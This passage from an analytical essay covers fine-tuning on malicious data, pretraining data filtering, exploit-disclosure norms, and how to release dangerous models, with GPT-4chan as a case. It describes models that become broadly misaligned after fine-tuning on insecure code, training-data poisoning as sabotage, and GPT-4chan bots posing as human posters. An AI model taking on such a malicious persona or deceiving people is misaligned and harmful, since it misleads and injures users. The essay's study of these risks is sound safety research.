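where r is the share of bad answers before fine-tuning and r′ the share afterwards. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that every answer became bad. Averaged across their eight models, insecure code produced no harmful answers at all to the eight well-known questions from the original study. Yet Δ for discrimination was 0.18, which is a substantial change. They trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of the variation between models may be due to chance.

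### Why a narrow task changes other answers

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, to compare the model before and after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice. The feature with the strongest influence on misalignment was normally most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models give fewer.

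Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. Fine-tuning it on code with security flaws that nobody asked for makes a malicious character more likely, because such a character would write that code. The same character also gives malicious answers on other subjects. This would explain why the teaching dataset had a weaker effect, since a well-meaning teacher might write the same code.

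Schreiber and Goldstein emphasise how long training lasts. They saved copies of each model during training and found that it usually learned to write insecure code before its other answers changed. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping training earlier would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90 per cent of the new skill. The two explanations are compatible, because a malicious character might become dominant only after the model has learned the task.

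Early stopping takes little extra work, but a team has to know when to stop. Schreiber and Goldstein chose the stopping point by testing each saved copy of the model for misalignment. If the test missed a hidden change, the team would choose the wrong copy.

Most of this evidence comes from code and advice that language models wrote. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on ordinary human writing, which caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Posts by real criminals might have a stronger effect than ordinary writing, or a weaker one than thousands of uniform examples of bad code.

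### What Betley and colleagues released

Betley and colleagues published their insecure, secure and teaching datasets. They also released the weights of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open programming model, fine-tuned on the insecure code. They could not release their fine-tuned GPT-4o because OpenAI lets customers fine-tune its models but keeps the weights private.

There was a good scientific case for releasing this material. The finding was surprising, and other researchers could establish that it depended on the model, the questions and the scoring because they had the data. Dubiński and colleagues used the three datasets unchanged and found a weakness in the teaching control that the original researchers had missed.

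Publication probably added little risk. The dataset consists of programs with security flaws, which would teach an attacker little, and the model's harmful answers are disturbing but show no expertise. Somebody could sabotage a model by adding the data to another developer's training set, a danger Wang and colleagues also raise. But they produced similar datasets simply by asking GPT-4o for bad answers, so withholding the original would not have prevented such sabotage. The same reasoning would not justify releasing a model that writes working malware.

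### Testing beyond the task

Emergent misalignment is a reason to test a model on subjects other than the one it was trained for. Comparing generated scripts with real malware, as Pianese and colleagues did, cannot detect a change in a model's answers to medical questions. Broader testing matters most if other people will use the model as a general assistant, as they might once its weights are public.

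The test should include questions that resemble the training data in wording or format, since several altered models appeared normal without such cues. It should also compare the model with one fine-tuned on harmless answers to the same requests, to separate the effect of malicious content from that of fine-tuning in general.

A team can try to repair a model that fails by fine-tuning it further on benign data. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated harmful answers from the altered GPT-4o with just 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 examples of helpful conversation, after which harmful answers to ordinary questions were very rare. With the Python instruction, the rate was 0.41 per cent, about ten times the rate on ordinary questions.

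A model trained on malicious code may pass its tests and still behave harmfully, so it is also sensible to isolate it. The team can keep the model on a closed system, without access to email, the internet or other people's files, until they finish testing. This limits the damage from behaviour that nobody thought to test for, but it doesn't help after the team publishes the weights.

### Leaving dangerous text out of pretraining

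A developer can also try to stop a model from learning dangerous knowledge at all. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. The researchers, mainly from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove that biology.

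The filter had two stages. A program first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of biological keywords and cleared the rest, more than 90 per cent of the total. A small classifier then selected which of the flagged documents to remove. The two stages together took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which amounted to 8.42 per cent of the main training set.

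O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on the remaining questions. On a harder version, in which the model did not see the options together, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

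Filtering was also hard to undo. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weights model to restore a suppressed ability, and a few hundred steps usually defeat safeguards added after pretraining. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing biology. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found a similar benefit when they removed medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less harm to other abilities. For their largest models, filtering had the same effect on medical knowledge as cutting training compute by a factor of 7,000.

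Filtering does not stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking, a later safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous text, prevented this. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

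The team released its models and code but withheld the text that the filter had removed. Releasing the models added little risk because they had less knowledge of the filtered material than other open models of their size. The removed text would have been a convenient collection for anyone trying to restore that knowledge.

### Adding 4chan posts to pretraining

A second experiment seems to support the opposite policy. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on clean web text mixed with posts from 4chan, the message board used to train GPT-4chan. They kept the amount of clean text constant and varied the share of 4chan posts from zero to 25 per cent.

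As expected, models that had trained on 4chan produced more abusive text without intervention. They were also easier to correct. The most effective method was steering, which pushes a model away from abuse by adjusting its internal activity as it writes. The table gives average toxicity, from 0 to 100, for prompts from the ToxiGen test.

| Method of correction | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan posts |
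|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |

Li and colleagues think that a model needs enough examples of abuse to represent it distinctly. Inside a model, each feature of a text corresponds roughly to a direction, and there are more features than there is room for separate directions. The researchers define the entanglement of feature i as

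Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i,

where vᵢ is a vector of length 1 that gives the feature's direction. A value near 0 means that a developer can adjust the feature without affecting others. In a small artificial model, a rare feature became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it. In the larger models, simple classifiers that read the internal activity also identified toxic text more accurately after training on 4chan.

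The benefit had limits. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan posts made up 10 per cent of the training data, and rose again beyond that. Strong steering also made the 4chan model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its loss from 2.62 to 3.23. Weak steering did very little harm to prediction, so it may be the more useful result. All the models were small by current standards, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right proportion for themselves.

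### Knowledge and tendencies

The two experiments need not conflict. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, such as a laboratory method that only a few documents describe. A model cannot easily work out such facts from other text. Abusiveness is a tendency that requires no special knowledge, so a model can pick it up from ordinary language even if the developer removes the worst examples. Their test of another team's model, trained without toxic text, fits this explanation, since the model did not consistently resist attempts to make it harmful.

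Li and colleagues tested how easily a developer can suppress a behaviour, while O'Brien and colleagues tested how easily an outsider can restore an ability. Steering happens while a model is running, so somebody who downloads the weights can leave it out and use the more abusive version, with a toxicity of 49.50. Adding hateful text to the training data is therefore easier to defend when the developer runs the model as a service than when it releases the weights.

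These findings support excluding precise, dangerous knowledge from a general-purpose model that doesn't need it, especially if the developer plans to release the weights. They don't support removing all hateful text, which may make a model worse at recognising abuse. A team whose model has to recognise or write malware can't use exclusion, so it has to rely on restricting access.

### Whether exclusion would work for malware

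The results for biology may not carry over to malicious code. A program that encrypts a victim's files uses many of the same functions as one that makes backups, so a model could learn most of the skills needed to write it from ordinary software. Filtering might work better for specific facts, such as how to exploit a flaw in a particular product.

The PowerShell experiment gives some reason for doubt. Pianese and colleagues needed only about a million tokens of malicious code to train general programming models to write malware effectively, whereas the filtered models resisted 300 million tokens of biology text. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the programming models were probably pretrained on some malicious code and the experiment did not include a version pretrained without it.

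A filter for malicious code could also remove much of what defenders write. A list of keywords such as "exploit" and "payload" would flag security advisories and reports on attacks, which are the main training material for models like Foundation-Sec-8B. Filtering by token might work better, since it could remove a working exploit from a report and keep the explanation of how to fix the flaw.

Excluding data also works less well when an attacker can easily obtain it elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues ran their fine-tuning attack in about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so computing power is little obstacle. They expect good data to be harder to get, and note that the biology questions and documents they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce. For malware, public collections such as VirusShare and the PowerShell dataset that Pianese and colleagues released already provide much of the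 data. Anyone who publishes such a dataset makes other developers' filtering easier to undo and should count that as part of the risk.

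## Publishing exploits, and whether the same rules fit models

Long before anyone trained a model on attack code, security researchers were arguing about whether to publish it. Someone who finds a software flaw can publish everything at once (full disclosure), tell the vendor first and the public later (coordinated disclosure), or keep the flaw secret (non-disclosure).

### The dispute over software flaws

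In the early 1990s Carnegie Mellon's CERT team, which collects reports of software flaws, normally didn't disclose a flaw until the vendor had a fix. Critics complained that vendors ignored private reports, and in 1993 some of them started Bugtraq, a mailing list for publishing flaws in full. Their best argument is that attackers may already be using a flaw, in which case secrecy protects only the attackers. Users who know about it can at least change a setting or disconnect a machine. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) summarises research by Bilge and Dumitras, who used data from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. Those attacks lasted 312 days on average.

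Bilge and Dumitras also found strong evidence for coordinated disclosure. Attacks increased by as much as 100,000 times once the flaws became public. Publication gives all attackers access to a flaw that usually only a few knew about. Since only the vendor can normally repair commercial software, supporters of coordinated disclosure want the vendor to have time to fix a flaw before it becomes public.

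One argument for keeping software flaws secret is that there are so many of them. Eric Rescorla argued in 2004 that if a program has very many flaws, fixing one hardly reduces what attackers can find, while announcing it endangers everyone who is slow to install the patch. Secrecy also does little harm if nobody else is likely to find the same flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated in 2017 that outsiders discover about 5.7 per cent of a typical stockpile of secret flaws each year. But secrets can leak, as happened in April 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an exploit that the US National Security Agency had kept for its own use. A month later, the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread around the world.

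Deadlines became the usual compromise. The finder tells the vendor about the flaw privately and sets a date for publication, so the vendor has time to write a patch but cannot delay indefinitely. CERT adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made 90 days the common standard. The Verge reported in 2020 that vendors sometimes took more than six months to fix a flaw when the team began in 2014. Project Zero could extend the deadline by 14 days for a vendor whose patch was nearly ready, and allowed only seven days if attackers were already exploiting the flaw.

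The right length depends partly on how likely someone else is to find the flaw in the meantime. If other people find it at a constant rate λ, the chance that at least one of them does so within a time T is

P = 1 − e^(−λT).

At the RAND rate, a 90-day delay carries a risk of about 1.4 per cent that someone else will find the flaw, which seems small enough to accept in order to get a patch. If half of all secret flaws were found again within a year, the risk would be about 16 per cent over 90 days and about 6 per cent over 30 days.

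### When academics must report a flaw

Academics have an additional reason to delay reporting a flaw, because it is more impressive in a paper if nobody has heard of it. In its ethics guidelines for USENIX Security '26, however, USENIX expected researchers to tell the responsible party about a vulnerability as soon as they discovered it, unless they had "strong and convincing reasons" for waiting. It reasoned that an attacker might find the flaw independently and that vendors need time to respond. Researchers who wanted to wait had to explain why the delay was best for users or the public, and reviewers could reject a paper if the researchers had neither reported the flaw before submission nor justified the delay.

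The rule governs when researchers warn the vendor, not when they tell the public. USENIX suggested that researchers report flaws affecting many companies through a coordinator such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Researchers also had to state in their papers whom they had told and what happened as a result.

### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

On 2 March 2021 Microsoft released patches for four flaws in Exchange, its email server software, and announced that a Chinese hacking group was exploiting them. Eight days later Nguyen Jang, a researcher in Vietnam, posted proof-of-concept code to GitHub, a code-sharing site that Microsoft owns. The code combined two of the flaws, and GitHub removed it within hours.

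In Vice's *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on GitHub*, a GitHub spokesperson explained that the code targeted a recently disclosed flaw that attackers were exploiting. Jang accepted the removal. He said he had wanted to warn people to install the patch, and that the code didn't work without changes. Other researchers got it working with some adjustments.

The removal angered many security professionals. Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities* (2021) quotes Dave Kennedy, founder of the security firm TrustedSec, who objected that Microsoft had removed a researcher's code for attacking a Microsoft product after the company had released a patch. Tavis Ormandy of Project Zero thought the benefits of sharing such tools outweighed the risks, even though professionals couldn't get them without attackers getting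 them too. But Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at Kryptos Logic, called the publication reckless because so many servers were still vulnerable. According to the security firm Palo Alto Networks, about 125,000 were still unpatched the day before Jang posted his code.

Jang had done nothing unusual by the standards of coordinated disclosure, since researchers often publish exploits once a patch is available. The dispute was about whether researchers should also wait until most users have installed the patch. Removing the code achieved little because copies remained on archive sites.

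GitHub then asked for public comments on a new policy. In *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (Hanley, 2021), its chief security officer distinguished actively harmful content from code stored for research. He announced the final version in June in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (GitHub, 2021). Under this policy, GitHub explicitly permits exploits and malware that have a research use, assumes that people post them with good intentions, and lets users appeal restrictions.

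GitHub may still restrict a particular copy in rare cases of very widespread abuse, to disrupt an attack that is using the site to deliver the code. It usually does so by requiring visitors to log in. The 2021 removal would be harder to justify under this wording, because GitHub's stated reason was that attackers were exploiting the flaw, not that they were fetching Jang's code from its site. The policy is stricter for npm, GitHub's library of ready-made JavaScript packages, because people use it mainly to install and run code.

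### Whether published exploit code helps attackers

The largest comparison of early and late exploit publication is *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* (2021), by the research firm Cyentia Institute. It covers almost 60,000 flaws published between 2017 and 2020, using repair records from nearly 500 organisations and attack data from the security company Fortinet. Kenna Security, which sells software for deciding what to patch first, commissioned the study and supplied much of the data.

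Exploit code existed for 6.5 per cent of the flaws, attackers had exploited 3.7 per cent, and both were true of 1.3 per cent. Attackers had therefore exploited 20 per cent of the flaws with exploit code and about 2.6 per cent of the others. The code did not necessarily cause the attacks, since researchers and attackers both prefer popular software, and researchers sometimes write an exploit because attacks have already started.

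Cyentia then compared exploit code released before a patch with code released afterwards. When the code came first, attacks occurred 98 days earlier on average. Organisations also took longer to fix these flaws, about 63 days on average compared with 53 when the patch came first, and security companies were slower to produce rules for detecting attacks. These results contradict the claim that publishing an exploit early speeds up patching.

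Cyentia's claim to have ruled out every other explanation for the earlier attacks is too strong. People may publish an exploit before a patch because attackers are already using the flaw or because the vendor is unusually slow, and either could lead to earlier attacks even without the published code. The evidence that early publication doesn't speed up repairs is more convincing than the 98-day estimate.

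Publishing exploit code after the patch does less harm than publishing it before, but still does some. Defenders generally stayed ahead of attackers when the patch came first. However, among the flaws that attackers exploited, those with public exploit code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as the rest, across six times as many organisations. An earlier volume, Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction*, found that detected attacks increased fivefold when exploit code came out.

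A simple model explains why the speed of installation matters so much. If X(t) is the chance that a working exploit exists by time t, and U(t) is the share of systems still unpatched, the share that attackers could break into is roughly

E(t) = X(t) × U(t).

*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) used measurements available at the time to estimate that this share peaks at 41 per cent after 55 days and is still 8.5 per cent after a year. Developing exploits faster changed the estimate a lot, and writing patches faster changed it the least. Publishing a working exploit raises X to 1 immediately, so it helps users only if it also makes U fall faster, and Cyentia found no sign that it does.

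These studies do not measure every benefit of publication. Defenders use exploits to test patches and train staff. Vendors may also write safer software over time because they expect outsiders to expose their mistakes. But for a single dangerous flaw, the evidence favours waiting to publish the exploit until the patch is out, and probably for a few weeks after that.

### Export controls on intrusion software

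In 2013, governments created a different obstacle to sharing exploits. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries, including the US and most of Europe, to restrict exports of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. Its members were concerned about companies selling spyware to repressive governments, so they added controls related to "intrusion software", meaning programs that evade a computer's defences to take data or run an outsider's instructions.

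The controls covered systems and programs for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. The control on technology alarmed security researchers, because a detailed explanation of how an exploit works might count as such technology. A researcher could then need a government licence to warn a vendor in another country or to discuss a flaw with a foreign colleague. The US published a broad draft of its own rules in 2015 and withdrew it after heavy criticism. That year Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a hacking contest in Tokyo because complying was difficult.

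Wassenaar has always exempted information in the public domain, so publishing an exploit required no licence, while privately warning a foreign vendor might have required one. The controls could therefore have encouraged full disclosure.

In December 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement exempted technology shared for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response from their export controls. The exemption applies to exchanges with those responsible for fixing the problem or coordinating the response. The members also narrowed the controls on programs that operate intrusion software, which now cover only programs that command and control it and exclude ordinary software updates. The US adopted rules based on this version in 2021.

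These changes protect researchers who report flaws but may not protect those who share models. A model fine-tuned to write exploits could count as software specially designed to generate intrusion software. The exemptions for disclosure and incident response cover technology but not such software. A team might therefore need a licence to send the weights privately to a trusted foreign laboratory but not to post them publicly, even though sharing them privately is safer.

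### Shevlane and Dafoe's argument

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but initially withheld the largest versions. It called this gradual release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics also drew on that field, and argued that attackers could easily build their own model and that defenders needed to study the threat. One of two students who reproduced GPT-2 pointed out that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month.

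*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that comparisons between publishing exploits and publishing models assume too much. Publishing dangerous knowledge helps attackers only if they can use it and would not have obtained it anyway. It helps defenders if they also lacked the knowledge and there is an effective defence they can spread with reasonable effort and expense. For software flaws, these conditions often favour publication. A vendor can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically.

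Flaws in other fields can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI is often closer to the lock case because it can exploit social habits. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting the way people recognise each other by voice. Nobody can patch that habit, and few would want to. Automatic detection may help, but attackers can practise against a public detector, as they can with malware classifiers.

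They also reject the excuse that another team will soon publish the same thing. If every team reasoned this way, all of them would publish, so researchers should ask what policy they would want the whole field to follow. They think publication most helps attackers of middling ability, who can apply an idea but could not have developed it. Who benefits also depends on what is published. A scientific insight mainly helps experts, code helps people with less skill, and trained weights help those who cannot afford the training.

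Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research increases misuse in a significant fraction of cases, more often than publishing software flaws does. Their argument is theoretical and leaves out the other benefits of open science. Their account of software is also somewhat optimistic. Cyentia found that even when the patch came before the exploit, organisations took 97 days to fix half of the affected systems.

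### Applying the argument to a model trained on exploits

Suppose a team fine-tunes a language model to write exploits, using a public archive such as the Exploit Database, and wants to release the weights. The case for publishing this model is stronger than for the voice imitator because exploits target software rather than social habits.

The team has no single vendor to notify. Vendors of the programs in the archive can already see the exploits there, but the model may also write exploits for flaws that are not in the archive. The team could run the model on important programs and report the flaws it finds, as USENIX would expect, but it could never test every program. USENIX had no equivalent rule for the tool itself. In its guidelines, USENIX notes that both attackers and defenders could use a faster way of finding flaws, and asks researchers to think broadly about the good and bad effects.

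The nearest equivalent to private notice is to give defenders the model first. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which offered Claude Mythos Preview to a group of large US companies so they could look for flaws in their own and open-source software. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking. Its hacking ability came from improvements in reasoning about code and working independently, so a policy that covers only models trained on malicious data would not apply to it.

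Nobody can reliably recall a published exploit, as the copies of Jang's code showed, and the same is true of such a model once people have downloaded it. Even if the developer releases a safer version, attackers can keep using the old one. An exploit becomes less useful as people install the patch, but attackers can use the model to find other flaws after vendors patch the first ones. The model becomes less dangerous only as software improves or as better models make it obsolete.

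A model has one large advantage over an exploit because defenders can use it to find unreported flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares the Glasswing companies, which had access to a frontier model, with Chinese technology companies, which could not get it. The Glasswing companies more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, and vendors fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Independent researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing companies' software reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products, so some of the benefit probably spread to firms without the model.

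The share of the Glasswing companies' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell from 1.4 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. Mosk suggests that the companies were finding flaws before attackers did. But the number of exploited flaws did not change, so the share fell because the companies disclosed more flaws, which would have lowered it even if nobody had prevented an attack. The result is better evidence that the extra disclosures did little to help attackers than that the model stopped attacks. The study also covers patches that vendors released but does not measure whether users installed them.

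Glasswing's results came from giving a model to defenders while withholding it from almost everyone else, so they support giving defenders a head start but provide little evidence about open release. If the weights were public, defenders could still check their code before shipping it, but attackers could search for flaws in all the older software that nobody maintains. A deadline for publishing a flaw makes sense because a patch normally removes most of the danger, but there is no comparable date after which a model that writes exploits becomes safe to publish.

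### More flaws and shorter deadlines in 2026

The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities published in 2026 by 13 November, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another tracker's count was slightly lower but still more than double the 48,150 it recorded for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. Anthropic's own programme accounted for only a small part of the increase, with 442 credited vulnerabilities. Microsoft averaged about 100 security advisories a month before June and issued 1,415 in October, according to *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026).

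Attackers are also exploiting more flaws, but estimates of the increase differ. Additions to the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities rose by 37 per cent in a year, while published vulnerabilities rose by 105 per cent. VulnCheck thinks the share of published vulnerabilities that are exploited has stayed at about 1.4 per cent, which would mean that the number exploited has roughly doubled. Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two-thirds in the monthly rate (Greig 2026, *Google*). Google's researchers attribute the rise mainly to attackers quickly exploiting flaws that already had patches.

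A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, and AI makes it easier to work backwards from the patch to the flaw. A headline in The Decoder reads *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Open-source projects are especially exposed because they make their repairs in public. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 vulnerabilities with a fix on GitHub and found that the fix was public before the official disclosure in 97.1 per cent of cases, by a median of 18 days. Some developers have responded by describing their fixes in less detail. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Ruano Rincón, 2026), a mailing-list discussion, quotes the Linux developer Willy Tarreau as saying that he now removes unneeded details from his descriptions of changes and releases the fix without an embargo.

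Software flaws have become easy to find, but checking and fixing them still takes a lot of work. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used file-transfer program curl, stopped paying for reports in February 2026 after receiving many that AI had invented. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a later flood of much better reports, many of them duplicates because people run the same tools. Each takes hours or days to assess. According to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026), Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its open-source reward programme for a similar reason. Large organisations are also struggling with patching. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to install patches, and that several recent outages may have been caused by rushed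 patching.

Anthropic has responded by shortening the deadlines in its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, vendors will have 30 days to fix serious ones and 45 days to fix others, down from 90. Anthropic may allow 14 more days if the vendor is making progress. It will generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. It also tries to agree with each project on a manageable number of reports.

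Limiting the number of reports conflicts with reporting every flaw immediately. If a model finds 500 flaws in a program that two volunteers maintain, sending all 500 at once may delay the most urgent repairs, but holding some back leaves users exposed to flaws that somebody already knows about. Under the USENIX rule, an academic team would have had to justify holding reports back. It would have a good argument if it reported the most serious flaws first and offered tested fixes.

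The new tools strengthen one part of the case for full disclosure. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026), a former head of security for the Go programming language argues that secrecy matters much less when attackers can use their own models to find the same flaws. The duplicate reports at curl support his argument. But full disclosure was also meant to pressure vendors who ignored private reports, and pressure does not help a maintainer who already has more reports than they can read.

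Coordinated disclosure is therefore still useful, though it offers less protection than it used to. Greg (2026), a contributor to the same open-source security mailing list, argues that AI has sped up reporting more than repair, so abandoning embargoes would only interrupt maintainers more often. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, likewise defends a process based on human judgement and trust. Shorter deadlines are reasonable where the finder supplies a good patch and the vendor can distribute it automatically. They are riskier for hospital equipment or old industrial systems, whose owners may need months to test a change.

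Keeping a flaw from its vendor has become the hardest position to defend, because the low rediscovery rate RAND estimated in 2017 probably no longer holds. Withholding exploit code after a patch also delays attacks less, now that a capable attacker can generate the code from the patch. Withholding it still hinders attackers who lack a good model or the skill to use one, so the value of withholding an exploit increasingly depends on which models those attackers can get.

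## Releasing the model: open, gated or withheld

A team that has trained a model on malicious data must decide both when to release it and how other people may use it, whereas an exploit writer mainly has to decide when to publish. The team can post the weights publicly, send them only to approved applicants, run the model on its own computers and answer requests, or keep it private. When a dispute arose over GPT-4chan in June 2022, Hugging Face had no way to limit downloads to approved users and no content policy for harmful models. It released a gating feature within days and a content policy two months later.

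### The GPT-4chan case

Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, spent about three months on the project. He fine-tuned GPT-J, an open language model from EleutherAI, on a dataset that academics had already published. The dataset contained 134.5 million posts from three and a half years of /pol/, 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, where racist and antisemitic posts are common.

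Kilcher then used the model to run a bot that posted on the board anonymously, and later added nine more. *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022) reports that the bots wrote 30,000 posts over two 24-hour periods, about a tenth of all posts on the board. Some users suspected a bot, while others suspected a government agent or a team of people. Empty messages eventually revealed the bots, which produced them because the model had learned from posts that consisted only of a picture, but the bots could not post pictures.

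On 3 June 2022 Kilcher published a video about the experiment, which he called a prank. He had put the weights on Hugging Face, where a widget let visitors try the model in a browser. He released code for running the model on a server but not the code for the bots. In the documentation, he warned that the model would very likely produce offensive text and advised against using it in the real world without strict limits.

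Critics soon responded on the model's page. KCramer wrote in *Decision to Post* that training and testing such a model was understandable, but letting it make more than 30,000 unfiltered posts was not. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, proposed registered access, a system that medical researchers use for sensitive data. Applicants describe their research and sign an agreement on how they will use the data. For one collection, MIMIC, they must also take a course in research ethics. Oakden-Rayner wanted the same system for any model that could do harm.

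Kilcher asked Oakden-Rayner for a concrete instance of harm from GPT-4chan that would not be possible with GPT-2, GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words", all of which were freely available.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wrote that the company would have tried to discourage the bot experiment if Kilcher had asked. But at first he kept the model online, provided that Kilcher warned people about its problems and the widget was off. Delangue thought the field could learn from testing what such a model did and how it compared with others. He also thought the model could help researchers study 4chan text, some of which was already in the training data of large language models.

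Another user replied that the weights were a greater danger than the widget, because anyone who had them could generate and post abuse in bulk. Hugging Face then hurriedly released its gating feature and applied it to GPT-4chan, and soon disabled access altogether. By that time people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, according to Andrey Kurenkov's *Lessons from the GPT-4Chan Controversy* (2022) in The Gradient. One user had already copied the weights to the Internet Archive and posted the link in the same Hugging Face discussion.

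Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before the release, but its gating feature was not ready. Kurenkov points out that Kilcher could still have restricted access by asking researchers to email him, as he did for the records of the bots' conversations.

### Training, posting and release

On 21 June two Stanford professors, Liang and Reich (2022), circulated a statement condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan. By 5 July it had 360 signatures, including those of the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and of Antonis Papasavva, lead author of the dataset Kilcher had used. Liang and Reich accepted that training a model on toxic speech could be reasonable, for example to detect such speech. They objected to using the model to post tens of thousands of hateful comments without identifying it as a bot.

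Dustin Tran, a researcher at Google Brain, opposed both the model's unrestricted deployment and the letter. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* quotes him as saying that condemning a single independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". Tran had a point, since the letter itself said that the field had no shared norms for developing and deploying such models. But the rule against experimenting on people without their consent is much older than language models, and Kilcher's bots plainly broke it. The letter would have been harder to defend if it had censured Kilcher for publishing the weights, because there was little agreement on that question.

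Training the model, letting it post and releasing it each affected different people, so an argument about one does not settle the others:

- Training on posts that were already public harmed few people directly. Kurenkov lists four earlier projects that had trained or used models to generate hate speech in order to improve detection. None had released a model trained to generate it.
- The bots deceived people on the board, who may have included teenagers. This would have been wrong even if Kilcher had deleted the weights the next day.
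- Releasing the weights let strangers decide how to use the model. Kilcher was right that the bot experiment did not by itself show that the weights should be private. However, it did show that the model could pass for many human posters at once, which is relevant to what a downloader could do with it.

Kilcher argued that releasing the model made abuse hardly any easier. He had withheld the bot code, most websites require users to log in, and even 4chan had eventually blocked him. If posting the text is the hard part, a better text generator adds little. Kurenkov replied that Kilcher had supplied a trained model, code to run it and an explanation of how he had made it, all of which would help a programmer who knew little about AI.

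Both arguments may be right, because they concern different people. The release would have helped only people who could program a bot but could not easily fine-tune GPT-J, and neither Kilcher nor his critics estimated how many there were. Kurenkov writes that the 1,400 downloads were clearly not by academics intending to use the model for research, but the count does not show why people downloaded it.

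### Why the truthfulness score proved little

Kilcher also defended the model on scientific grounds. GPT-4chan did slightly better than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and he said that training on 4chan "measurably leads to a more truthful model". Delangue mentioned the result when he explained why the model was useful.

On the multiple-choice part of the test, all three models did worse than somebody choosing at random. GPT-J and GPT-3 had learned popular false beliefs from their training text, so the wrong answers attracted them. A model in that position can improve by forgetting. If its accuracy is a, the accuracy of random guessing is c, and fine-tuning makes a share f of its answers random, the new accuracy is

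a′ = (1 − f)a + fc,

which is higher than a whenever a is below c. With invented figures, a model that scores 20 per cent on a test where guessing scores 25 per cent would rise to 22 per cent if two-fifths of its answers became random. Kurenkov suggests that fine-tuning GPT-J on random strings would have improved its score even more.

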